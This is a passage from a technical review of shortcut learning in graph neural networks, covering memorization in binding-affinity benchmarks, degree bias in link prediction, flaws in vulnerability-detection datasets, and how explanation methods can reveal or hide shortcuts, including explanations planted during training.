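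Ligand edges dominate in every network except GC-GNN. Mastropietro and colleagues find that ligand memory has a strong influence, but they also see signs that some networks rely more on interactions when binding is strong. They conclude in their abstract that the networks, depending on the model, "balance ligand memorization with learning of interaction patterns". Publicity for the study was less balanced, with Bajorath commenting in the Lamarr Institute's *AI revelation in drug research* that "the models mainly remember chemically similar molecules".

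The edge counts are weak evidence for either interpretation. The two explanation methods agree that GC-GNN uses interactions more for strong binders, but they disagree about GCN and GIN. The counts also depend on how many edges of each kind the graphs contain. Reliance on ligand edges does not show that a network memorized particular molecules, because it could instead have learned a general trend, such as larger ligands binding more tightly.

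GC-GNN made more use of interactions but had a larger error than GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. All six networks had much smaller errors at medium affinities (0.53 to 0.90) than at low and high ones (1.47 to 1.74). Networks that mostly predicted values near the average would produce the same pattern.

### Near-copies in the PDBbind benchmark

A more direct test for memory is to remove from the training data whatever the network could have remembered. Developers train most affinity predictors on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 protein–ligand complexes with measured affinities, and test them on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein, ligand, binding position and affinity.

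To test how well a model could predict affinities from such matches alone, they wrote a program that learns nothing and simply averages the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published neural networks. When the program compared only the ligands, the correlation was still 0.707.

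Graber and colleagues then removed the close matches, along with many near-duplicates inside the training set, and called the result CleanSplit. They retrained Pafnucy, a convolutional network, and two graph-based models: GenScore and their own GEMS. They could not retrain most other leading models, often because the code or the training data were not public. The errors on CASF-2016 rose:

| Method | RMSE, original training data | RMSE, CleanSplit |
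|---|---|---|
| Look up five similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Look up five similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

GenScore's error after cleaning was 1.362, and its performance dropped much less than Pafnucy's. The best evidence that cleaning helped comes from 144 CASF complexes that had no close match in PDBbind even before cleaning. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the original data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit, although CleanSplit is smaller. Training on the near-copies had improved the benchmark score but made the network's predictions for new complexes less accurate.

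The cleaning rule can leave misleading neighbours in the training set. It removes a similar training complex only if its affinity is within one pK unit of the test complex's, because Graber and colleagues wanted to keep cases where a small structural change alters binding a lot. If a test complex has a pK of 7 and two near-copies in training have values of 7.3 and 9, the rule removes only the first. A model that copies its neighbours is then likely to do worse than if both had been removed, so some of the rise in error may come from the misleading neighbours that remain rather than the loss of helpful ones.

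Researchers disagree more about what GEMS has learned. Its error grows when the protein is deleted from the input, which Graber and colleagues take as a sign of "a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions". However, the increase was 0.20 with the original data and 0.26 with CleanSplit, which is not a large difference. Even without the protein, GEMS beat both lookup programs. A network can also benefit from the protein without learning anything about how the protein touches the ligand. If the known ligands of one protein have an average pK of 8 and those of another an average of 5, recognising the protein is enough to reduce the error.

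*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), by a team that includes Graber, gives GEMS a harder test. For each of seven clusters of complexes with similar binding pockets, the team trained GEMS on data that excluded the whole cluster. The correlation between predicted and measured affinity averaged 0.470 on the excluded clusters, compared with 0.815 on CASF. GenScore's correlation was only 0.047 on one of the clusters. The team concluded that recent gains may partly reflect better memorisation. The 0.470 and 0.815 are not fully comparable, because CASF covers 57 protein families and a model can raise its correlation there just by telling the families apart. GEMS also learned something that transfers, since its correlation was positive on every cluster and reached 0.717 on one. Further training on 25 complexes from the excluded cluster raised the average to 0.537.

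Other groups had reached similar conclusions about the benchmark. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had already divided PDBbind so that similar proteins and ligands do not appear in both the training and test data, and retrained four predictors, including the graph network InteractionGraphNet. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), several published predictors lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on this split. Rose, Seidel and Langer (2026), in *GRIPHIN*, point out that researchers choose new designs based on earlier benchmark results, so models can become fitted to a test set even if none of its complexes resembles the training data.

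### Popular nodes in link prediction

In link prediction, a model finds the missing edges of a graph, such as pairs of people who probably know each other. The usual benchmark hides some real edges and mixes them with an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs. AUC measures how reliably the model scores the hidden edges above the unlinked pairs.

This way of choosing pairs reveals information about which pairs are hidden edges. A node with ten edges is ten times as likely to appear in a hidden edge as a node with one edge, but the two are equally likely to appear in a random pair. In a graph with 10 hubs that have 20 edges each and 90 other nodes that have two each, the hubs are 10% of the nodes but account for 200 of the 380 edge ends, or 53%. A pair that contains a hub is therefore much more likely to be a hidden edge than to be a random pair.

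Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, measured the effect on 90 graphs with 26 methods, including four graph neural networks, and used no node features. Preferential attachment, which only multiplies the degrees of the two nodes, ranked 13th of the 26 with an average AUC of 0.83.

A short calculation explains the high score. Suppose that the logarithm of node degree follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is roughly true of many networks. Drawing nodes from edges instead of from the list of nodes raises the mean log-degree by $\sigma^2$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The logarithm of the method's score is the sum of two log-degrees, so hidden edges score higher by $2\sigma^2$ on average. The difference between the score of a random hidden edge and that of a random pair has standard deviation $2\sigma$. If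 the degrees of linked nodes are otherwise independent, the integral that Aiyappa and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUC is 0.5 if all nodes have the same degree, 0.84 if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.98 if $\sigma = 2$. A method can thus come close to a perfect score without using any information about who is linked to whom.

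To remove the shortcut, Aiyappa and colleagues sampled unlinked pairs with the same bias toward high-degree nodes as the linked pairs. Preferential attachment fell to last place, with an AUC of 0.54. Among the graph networks, GIN fell from 9th to 20th, GCN rose from 14th to 2nd, and GAT stayed among the best. The old benchmark had therefore underrated some networks as well as overrating others.

GIN's fall does not prove that it relied on degree, because the new unlinked pairs contain more high-degree nodes, which tend to be close together in the graph, and this also makes the pairs harder to recognise. A second experiment by Aiyappa and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained the graph networks to separate edges from unlinked pairs, using either the old or the corrected sampling, and then used the resulting node vectors to find communities in synthetic graphs. GIN, GCN and GraphSAGE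 found the communities more accurately after training on corrected pairs, especially where degrees varied most. This suggests that training with the old sampling had made the networks rely on degree at the expense of other structure.

Whether degree is a wrong reason depends on the task. Popular people often make new friends faster, and the correction discards this information along with the sampling artefact. Aiyappa and colleagues support the correction with evidence that it makes the ranking of methods agree better with the ranking on a recommendation task, where a method must propose 50 likely partners for every node. Some methods clearly find more than degree. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) tested simple similarity scores on eight networks and found that they still outperformed a degree-only method after the correction.

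### Vulnerable functions without their context

Many researchers train networks to detect security flaws in software. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers and found that in 88% of them, the model receives a single function (a short, named piece of a program) and must decide whether it is vulnerable. Often the function does not contain enough information to decide. One example in the paper is a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program, and crashes if the number is zero. This can happen only if the rest of the program doesn't check the number first, and the model never sees that code.

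Risse and colleagues took 300 functions labelled vulnerable from three popular datasets and judged 151 of them to be truly vulnerable. For all 151, a reader would need code or other information from outside the function to confirm that it is vulnerable. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they also invented a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

Published models nevertheless score highly on these datasets. To find out how much a model could achieve without understanding code, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions found. The table adds the F1 of a program that calls every function vulnerable, which follows from the share of vulnerable labels in each dataset:

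| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | F1, always "vulnerable" | F1, word counts | F1, best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On Devign, F1 is not very informative, because labelling everything vulnerable scores about as well as a classifier based on word counts. Accuracy is more informative there, and the word-count classifier reached 63%, against 68% for the best published model. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the best model must use something else, which may or may not be a good reason for its predictions.

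Risse and colleagues ran no graph network themselves. The 0.68 on Devign comes from SNOPY, a graph-based network that is one of the published models in their comparison. SNOPY's designers tried to make it rely only on causal features by removing code unrelated to the vulnerability during training, but its score is not evidence that they succeeded.

Risse and colleagues write at one point that published models "rely on spuriously correlated features", but they later acknowledge that they did not prove this. A classifier that scores well on word counts shows that a shortcut is available, but it does not show that a different model uses it. A function can also contain useful evidence without settling whether it is vulnerable. For example, a function that fails to check the size of its input is more likely to be vulnerable, so a model that detects the missing check has a sensible reason for its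 guess.

In the BigVul sample, only 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable really were. Most of the others were labelled vulnerable because a security patch had changed them incidentally. A perfect detector would flag only the 39, which limits its F1 to 0.56. Even if the true figure were 49 in 100, the limit would be only about 0.66. A model that scores 0.96 must therefore get much of its score by predicting something other than vulnerability. It may have learned to recognise functions that security patches tend to change. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.64 for Devign, just below the best published score. For DiverseVul the limit is 0.79, which is too high to prove anything.

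Nobody has removed the shortcut and retrained the models, but an earlier test by Risse and Böhme comes close. They tested whether leading models could distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, which share most of the same words. The models did barely better than chance.

### How strong the proof is in each case

Showing that a benchmark rewards a shortcut is easier than showing that a particular network uses it. The planted binding rules provide the strongest case of a network using a shortcut. McCloskey and colleagues knew the right answer, changed parts of a molecule that the rule does not depend on, and saw the prediction flip. They used explanations to choose which parts to change, but their conclusion does not depend on the explanations being correct.

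Pafnucy lost much of its accuracy when near-copies were removed from the PDBbind training data, and GEMS improved on independent complexes. This is good evidence that memorization had inflated the scores, but it doesn't show how much the models learned about binding. The proof that link-prediction benchmarks reward predictions based on node degree is close to complete, because theory and experiment agree. The evidence that individual graph networks rely on degree is weaker, and rests mainly on the better communities they found after corrected training.

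In software security, high BigVul scores almost certainly reflect something besides vulnerability because of the label errors, but no experiment has identified what that is or tested whether a graph network relies on it. The edge counts of Mastropietro and colleagues are the weakest evidence of the five, because they come from explanation methods that contradict each other on some networks and no one deleted the highly ranked edges to see whether the predictions changed.

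## How explanation methods expose a shortcut

McCloskey and colleagues used explanations to decide which atoms to edit. Some explanation methods reveal a shortcut more clearly than others, as the chlorine network from the earlier toxicity example shows.

### Input gradients

An input gradient measures how much the network's output would change if one input changed slightly. Take a simplified molecule with three nodes in a row: a chlorine atom, a carbon atom and a nitro group, which counts as one node. The carbon receives a message from each neighbour, and the network computes its score from the two messages. This version of the chlorine network also responds weakly to nitro groups:

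$$\text{score} = 4\,x_{\text{Cl}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{nitro}} - 2$$

Both inputs are 1 here, so the score is 2.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.92 for "toxic". The gradient is 4 for chlorine and 0.5 for the nitro group. Shading each node by its gradient would make the chlorine atom dark and the nitro group pale, and a chemist would see at once that something was wrong.

Younesian and colleagues use gradients of this kind to find planted colour shortcuts. In one of their datasets, an attached motif determines the label of a random graph, but every training graph also contains a purple node for one label or a cyan node for the other. When the test graphs lacked these nodes, four ordinary GNNs scored between 51% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. An annotator cannot inspect every explanation, so one of their strategies selects the graphs whose gradients are concentrated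 on the fewest nodes, because they expected a network that has learned an easy shortcut to have very concentrated explanations. After an annotator's corrections, this strategy led to higher test accuracy than random selection in only four of eight comparisons, so concentration is at best a weak sign of a shortcut.

Gradients can also miss a shortcut completely. Suppose the network's response to chlorine rises until $x_{\text{Cl}}$ reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. At the actual value of 1, the gradient is zero, although removing the chlorine would reverse the prediction. Integrated Gradients, the method that McCloskey and colleagues used, avoids this by averaging the gradient while all inputs grow from zero to their actual values:

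$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so chlorine again gets a score of 4. The scores of all inputs add up to the network's output minus its output when every input is zero. Here the scores add up to 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the output is 2.5, compared with −2 when every input is zero.

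### A small mask that preserves the prediction

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph from which the network would still make the same prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

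$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the message along that edge, and adjust all the values by gradient descent. A similar mask selects node features. In the practical version, the method minimises the negative log-probability of the predicted class plus a penalty for large masks:

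$$-\ln p(\text{toxic}) + \lambda\,(m_{\text{Cl}} + m_{\text{nitro}})$$

For the three-node molecule, the possible explanations compare as follows:

| Edges kept | Probability of "toxic" | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Chlorine only | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Nitro only | 0.18 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

With the larger penalty, the best mask keeps only the chlorine edge and exposes the shortcut. With the smaller penalty, the best mask keeps both edges at full value, so the explanation doesn't show that the nitro group hardly matters. A chemist who saw the nitro group in the explanation might conclude that the network was sound.

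In tests on graphs with planted motifs, Ying and colleagues found GNNExplainer about 17% more accurate on average than gradients or attention weights. They counted an explanation as accurate if it marked the motif, which assumes the network used the motif.

One tests what the network used by removing edges, and the result depends on whether one blocks the message along an edge or deletes the edge from the graph. In a GCN, deletion also changes the link counts, so deleting the nitro edge in the example would raise the factor on chlorine's message to the carbon from 0.41 to 0.50. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compares blocking and deletion on identical GNNExplainer rankings. The measured quality of the rankings differed clearly between the two in 7 of 11 settings, and not always in the same direction.

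Another approach is to plant a shortcut and check that the network uses it. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) took nodes that a GNN had misclassified, linked each to training nodes with the same true label, and retrained the network. If the network then classified a node correctly, they took this as evidence that it had used the added edges, which they call decoys. They scored each explanation by the share of its marked edges that were decoys (precision) and the share of decoys that it marked (recall). For a node with five decoys, an explanation that marks ten edges, including four decoys, has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. None of the nine explainers was clearly best across all the paper's measures, which also cover faithfulness and agreement with human reasons.

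Rathee and colleagues could easily score how well explanation methods found the decoys because they had a list of them. Someone without the list would probably not have recognised the decoys, since a link between two papers on the same subject looks like a good reason to classify them together.

### Generating a graph for a class

Checking whether a network depends on chlorine in general would take many single explanations. *GNNInterpreter*, which Xiaoqi Wang and Han-Wei Shen developed, instead constructs a new graph that the network assigns strongly to a chosen class $c$. It maximises

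$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G),\, \bar\psi_c\big)$$

where $\phi_c(G)$ is the network's score for the class, $\psi(G)$ is its vector for the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs of the class. The cosine term, with weight $\mu$, keeps the generated graph similar to real ones. The method gives every possible edge a probability of existing and every node a probability for each type. It then raises the objective by gradient ascent and draws graphs from the resulting probabilities. Further terms limit the size of the graph and encourage it to be connected.

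For the chlorine network, the "toxic" graph would probably contain several chlorine atoms. On MUTAG, the graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups. When Wang and Shen left out the cosine term, the graph had no nitro groups but scored higher. They consider such a graph uninformative because it is unlike any real molecule. But it also shows that the network can be very confident without a nitro group, which can't be seen from the more realistic graph.

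The most instructive case is Motif, a synthetic dataset with coloured nodes. Four of its five classes each have their own motif, and the fifth contains graphs with none of them. A GCN reached a test accuracy of 0.9964. The generated graphs matched the true motifs for two of these four classes. For the other two, House-X (a house with extra diagonal links) and Complete-4 (four nodes all linked to one another), the generated graphs were wrong, yet the network gave them a probability of 1.

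Wang and Shen compared the generated House-X graph with the real motif and guessed that the network was using a rule based only on how many neighbours the nodes of each colour have and what colours those neighbours are. They designed eight false motifs that satisfy this rule and attached each of them, and the true motif, to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network classified 4,990 of the graphs with the true motif as House-X. It also gave this label to between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs with each false motif, about two thirds overall. On random graphs, its average probability for House-X was 0.000, so it was not simply prone to choosing that class.

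This is good evidence of a shortcut because it combines an explanation with a test on new graphs. The guessed rules are only approximate, though. In the same test for Complete-4, six of seven false motifs raised the network's average probability for that class to about 0.6, but the seventh left it near zero even though it also satisfied the guessed rule.

Nobody had planted these shortcuts, so the case shows more than a test with decoys would. But Wang and Shen noticed the problem because they knew what House-X should look like. For a real class of molecules with no known causal subgraph, they would have had nothing to compare the generated graph with.

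The method also revealed a default prediction that would be hard to see from explanations of single graphs. The generated graph for the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG had no distinctive pattern, and the network gave random graphs that label with an average probability of 0.93. The network seems to predict "non-mutagenic" unless it finds evidence against it. An explainer that must mark some atoms as the reason for a prediction will do so here even though no atom is the reason.

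### Logical rules over explanations

A generated graph is a poor way to express a rule such as "a house and a grid, but no wheel". *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer to express such rules. It collects explanation subgraphs from PGExplainer, groups similar ones into concepts, and learns a logical formula over the concepts that reproduces the network's predictions.

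In the synthetic dataset, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three motifs: a house, a grid and a wheel. The formula also put graphs with all three motifs into class 1. The network had made the same mistake and misclassified every training graph with all three. It had apparently learned "at least two" instead of "exactly two". The test set contained no graphs with all three motifs, so test accuracy could not reveal the error.

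The formula can only be as good as the subgraphs it starts from. On this dataset it agreed with the network on 96% of test graphs, but on real mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules it agreed on only 81%. A shortcut the network uses on the other 19% of molecules could easily be missing from the formula.

### Planted features in GRAFT

On many graphs, the shortcut may be a node feature, such as a word in a document, rather than a motif. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) ranks features by their importance to a whole class in node classification. It picks ten nodes per class, starting with the one whose hidden vector is closest to the class average. It then repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already picked, so that the ten cover the variety within the class. For each node, it computes Integrated Gradients for every feature from an all-zero baseline, then ranks the features by their average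 absolute attribution over the ten nodes. A language model can turn the top 15 features into a sentence or two, but the tests use only the ranking.

Sahoo and Mishra added a new yes-or-no feature $z$ to the data and linked it to one target class $c_0$:

$$P(z = 1 \mid y = c_0) = 1 - \sigma, \qquad P(z = 1 \mid y \neq c_0) = \sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, 95% of nodes in the target class had the feature, compared with 5% of the others. They trained a new network on the altered data and counted the feature as detected if GRAFT placed it in the top 20 for the target class. It came in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine:

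| Dataset | Original features | Rank, GCN | Rank, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 1 | – |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 1 | 1 |
| PubMed | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Actor | 931 | 2 | 1 |
| Squirrel | 2,089 | 3 | 1 |
| Wisconsin | 1,703 | 1 | 1 |

Chance cannot explain these ranks, even though each comes from a single random seed. On Cora, the feature also stayed in the top 20 when Sahoo and Mishra raised $\sigma$ to 0.4, which put it in 60% of the target class and 40% of the rest.

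The rankings show less clearly which class the feature supports, since it also entered the top 20 for 29 of the 44 other classes. This is probably because absolute values do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. A node outside the target class with the feature may get a large negative score, and one such node among ten could be enough to put the feature in the top 20. Sahoo and Mishra report that the signal was always strongest in the target class.

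A more important limitation, which Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge, is that simple counting would also have found the feature, because they deliberately made it common in the target class. Unlike a count, GRAFT provides evidence that the network's output depends on the feature. Demonstrating this advantage would require a network that had access to the feature but did not use it. GRAFT should then rank the feature low, while counting would still rank it high.

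### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Sahoo and Mishra knew which feature to look for, but an auditor may not. They suggest reading the top features for each class and flagging any with no clear connection to the label. However, the list may change between training runs. GATs trained on CiteSeer with different random seeds shared on average only about four of their top 20 features, although GCNs on Cora shared about 19. Some datasets identify words only by number, so an auditor cannot tell what the features mean. GRAFT also ranks only node features, so it would not reveal that a network relied on node degree or on the base graph in Spurious-Motif. On Squirrel, a GCN that kept only its top 20 features was about 20% accurate, which is chance level for five classes, so the full GCN probably relied mostly on structure.

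Even a stable and readable list of words cannot show whether any of them is a shortcut, because the list describes only the network, and the answer depends on where someone plans to use the network. For Cora's reinforcement-learning papers, GRAFT's top three words were "reward", "policy" and "agent". All three look sensible, but none determines a paper's subject, and a network that relied heavily on "policy" could misclassify a paper about public policy.

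Shortcuts are hardest to detect when the user has no particular one in mind. A user who suspects that the network relies on chlorine to predict toxicity can check fairly easily by explaining a "toxic" prediction for a molecule that contains chlorine and seeing whether the chlorine stands out. Without that suspicion, the user does not know which molecules to choose, and the explanation for a molecule without chlorine will not show chlorine, however much the network depends on it in other molecules.

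Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with image networks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class, then compared networks that relied on the planted signal with networks that did not. On images that contained the tag, gradient-based explanations usually marked it, but they often did so even for networks that did not rely on it, which would raise false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

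They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a network that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
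| Smoothed gradients | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the shortcut network, and among the warned groups, only the one that saw the importance of named concepts did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. The ratings support a slightly milder reading, because unwarned participants who saw gradients or concepts rated the shortcut network a point lower than the sound one. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

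Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relied on a planted signal, then tested the classifier on new networks. Given heatmaps of simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the signal, and it often succeeded even on images without the signal. However, they trained it separately for each signal, on explanations from 70 networks known to use that signal and 70 known not to. The result shows that the explanations contain the information, but the classifier could not have found a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

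A user can sometimes recognise an unsuspected shortcut immediately. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise an emotion partly from coughs added to the recordings. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. Anyone who played the marked moment would hear that a cough was the wrong reason, whereas few parts of a graph are so easy to interpret.

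The graph studies have not tested people as Adebayo and colleagues did. *GnnXemplar* (2025) reports a survey in which participants compared written explanations with subgraphs and chose which communicated the network's reasoning better. In the GRAFT study, annotators rated 34 written rules for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and gave 4 or 5 out of 5 in 93% of cases. Neither group had to find a shortcut. Younesian and colleagues took their corrections from the known motifs, so their experiments do not show whether a person would have noticed the coloured nodes.

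A program can also search for possible shortcuts automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) describes such a search for text classifiers, which screens many features. For each feature, it takes the examples that have the feature but not its usual label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than expected. In the toxicity example, these would be harmless molecules that contain chlorine. The screen fails if the data contain none. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) avoids the need for counterexamples by analysing a model's weights, and reports results for images, language and medicine. A similar search on graphs would need to consider subgraphs as well as features, and the number of possible subgraphs grows so quickly with size that the program could screen only a small fraction of them.

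## When an explanation hides the shortcut

An explanation can also hide a network's reliance on a shortcut, for instance by marking the nitro group as the reason for the chlorine network's prediction. Even self-explaining GNNs, which classify from the explanation subgraph alone, can give misleading explanations. Some predict almost perfectly while marking nodes that have nothing to do with the label, and several common faithfulness tests do not detect this.

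### A label passed on as a code

A self-explaining GNN has two parts. The extractor $e$ gives every node or edge of the input graph a relevance score between 0 and 1, and those with high scores form the explanation subgraph $R$. The classifier $g$ then predicts the label from $R$:

$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R)$$

Even though the classifier receives only $R$, $R$ may not contain the reason for the prediction. The extractor is itself a GNN that processes the whole graph, and it could often solve the task alone. It can work out the label and pass it to the classifier through its choice of subgraph.

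*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has randomly linked red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node without links. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Suppose the extractor marks the violet node when blue nodes are in the majority and the green node otherwise, and the classifier maps violet to "positive" and green to "negative". Every prediction is then correct, but the explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that determine the label. Every graph contains both a green and a violet node, so their presence cannot indicate the label. A second network could swap the roles of green and violet and be just as accurate, so the same explanation would accompany opposite predictions.

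Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate, and they prove that the usual training objectives allow them. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The label of each graph is a fixed function $\phi(G)$ of the graph.
- Every graph contains an anchor set, which is a set of nodes with one node $z_y$ for each class $y$.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that it gives each node either full relevance or a fixed baseline score.
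- The extractor marks at least one node.

Under these conditions, the pair

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

reaches the lowest possible expected loss for five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

The penalty for large explanations is the main reason. SMGNN adds $\lambda/|V|$ to the loss for every marked node, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph. In an RBGV graph with three red nodes, five blue ones, a green one and a violet one, marking all the blue nodes adds $0.5\lambda$, while marking only the violet node adds $0.1\lambda$. Both explanations allow a perfect prediction, so the violet node gives the lower loss. CAL has no such penalty, and its loss is the same for both.

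The theorem proves that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training finds them. It also makes the strong assumption that every graph contains anchor nodes, which a second theorem relaxes. There, the code can consist of whole subgraphs that occur in only some graphs. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, the loss is no higher than with the correct explanation.

### Planting a reassuring explanation

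To find out whether real networks can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues acted as an attacker who controls the training. They switched off the usual penalties and rewarded the extractor for marking nodes they had chosen in advance for each class. They used three designs. GSAT treats relevance scores as probabilities of keeping a node, SMGNN penalises size, and DIR, from Wu and colleagues' work on Spurious-Motif, keeps a fixed share of the graph.

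Besides RBGV, they used handwritten digits converted to graphs (MNISTsp), a set of 4,337 molecules that they call MUTAG, and sentences with an added comma and full stop (SST2P). The table shows test accuracy after normal training and after the attack:

| Dataset | Nodes the attack made the extractor mark | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | the green or the violet node | 100.0% → 99.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
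| MNISTsp | background pixels | 94.7% → 93.8% | 41.8% → 94.7% | 89.9% → 95.3% |
| MUTAG | hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6% → 79.6% | 76.1% → 77.5% | 79.2% → 78.2% |
| SST2P | the comma or the full stop | 84.0% → 82.6% | 84.3% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 82.8% |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations matched the planned ones with an F1 score above 92%. The exception was SMGNN, which scored 59% on SST2P, a dataset whose test sentences differ from its training sentences. Accuracy never fell by more than two points. DIR's accuracy on the digits more than doubled even though its explanations now contained only background, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the model had greatly improved.

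In RBGV, the network uses the right reason and only its explanation is false. In an experiment by Azzolin and colleagues, the explanation hides a real shortcut. They coloured two corner patches of each digit picture to indicate the label, and trained GSAT and SMGNN to mark only the digit and the patches next to it as their explanation. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 100%, and their explanations matched the digit with an F1 score of 99%. When the corners were given the colour of a different digit, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Guessing would give about 10%, so the networks were following the wrong colour. They also needed the digit, since accuracy fell to about 9% when it was blacked out.

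Someone checking these explanations would see the digit marked and have no reason to suspect that the network was using the corners. The result also shows that supervising a network's explanations can fail to correct the network, because here the supervision produced the right explanations while the network still relied on the corners.

### Sufficiency and necessity in numbers

In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues fitted the existing tests of faithfulness into two formulas:

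$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

$G'$ is an altered copy of the graph, and $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Copies drawn from $p_R$ keep the explanation and change the rest of the graph, and those from $p_C$ do the reverse. A faithful explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. To put both on a scale where higher is better, Azzolin and colleagues use $\exp(-\text{Suf})$ and $1 - \exp(-\text{Nec})$, then take their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value.

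The three-node molecule from the discussion of GNNExplainer can serve as an example. The chlorine network gave a probability of "toxic" of 0.92 with both the chlorine and the nitro edge, 0.88 with chlorine only, 0.18 with nitro only and 0.12 with neither. Let the test delete everything outside the explanation for sufficiency and everything inside it for necessity, and let $d$ be the difference in probability:

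| Explanation | Suf | Nec | exp(−Suf) | 1 − exp(−Nec) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Nitro group | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The nitro group alone scores low, which shows that it is a false explanation. But the explanation that marks both groups scores highest, even though the nitro group hardly affects the prediction.

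### Why most tests miss the code

Take an RBGV graph with two red nodes and one blue node, for which the degenerate network marks the green node and predicts "negative". The usual tests give these results:

- Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red and no blue nodes. A tie counts as negative, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation looks sufficient.
- Deleting the green node leaves the classifier without its code. It becomes completely uncertain, and the explanation looks necessary.
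- Deleting edges changes nothing, because only the numbers of red and blue nodes matter.
- Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another negative graph also changes nothing, because red nodes are still at least as numerous as blue ones.

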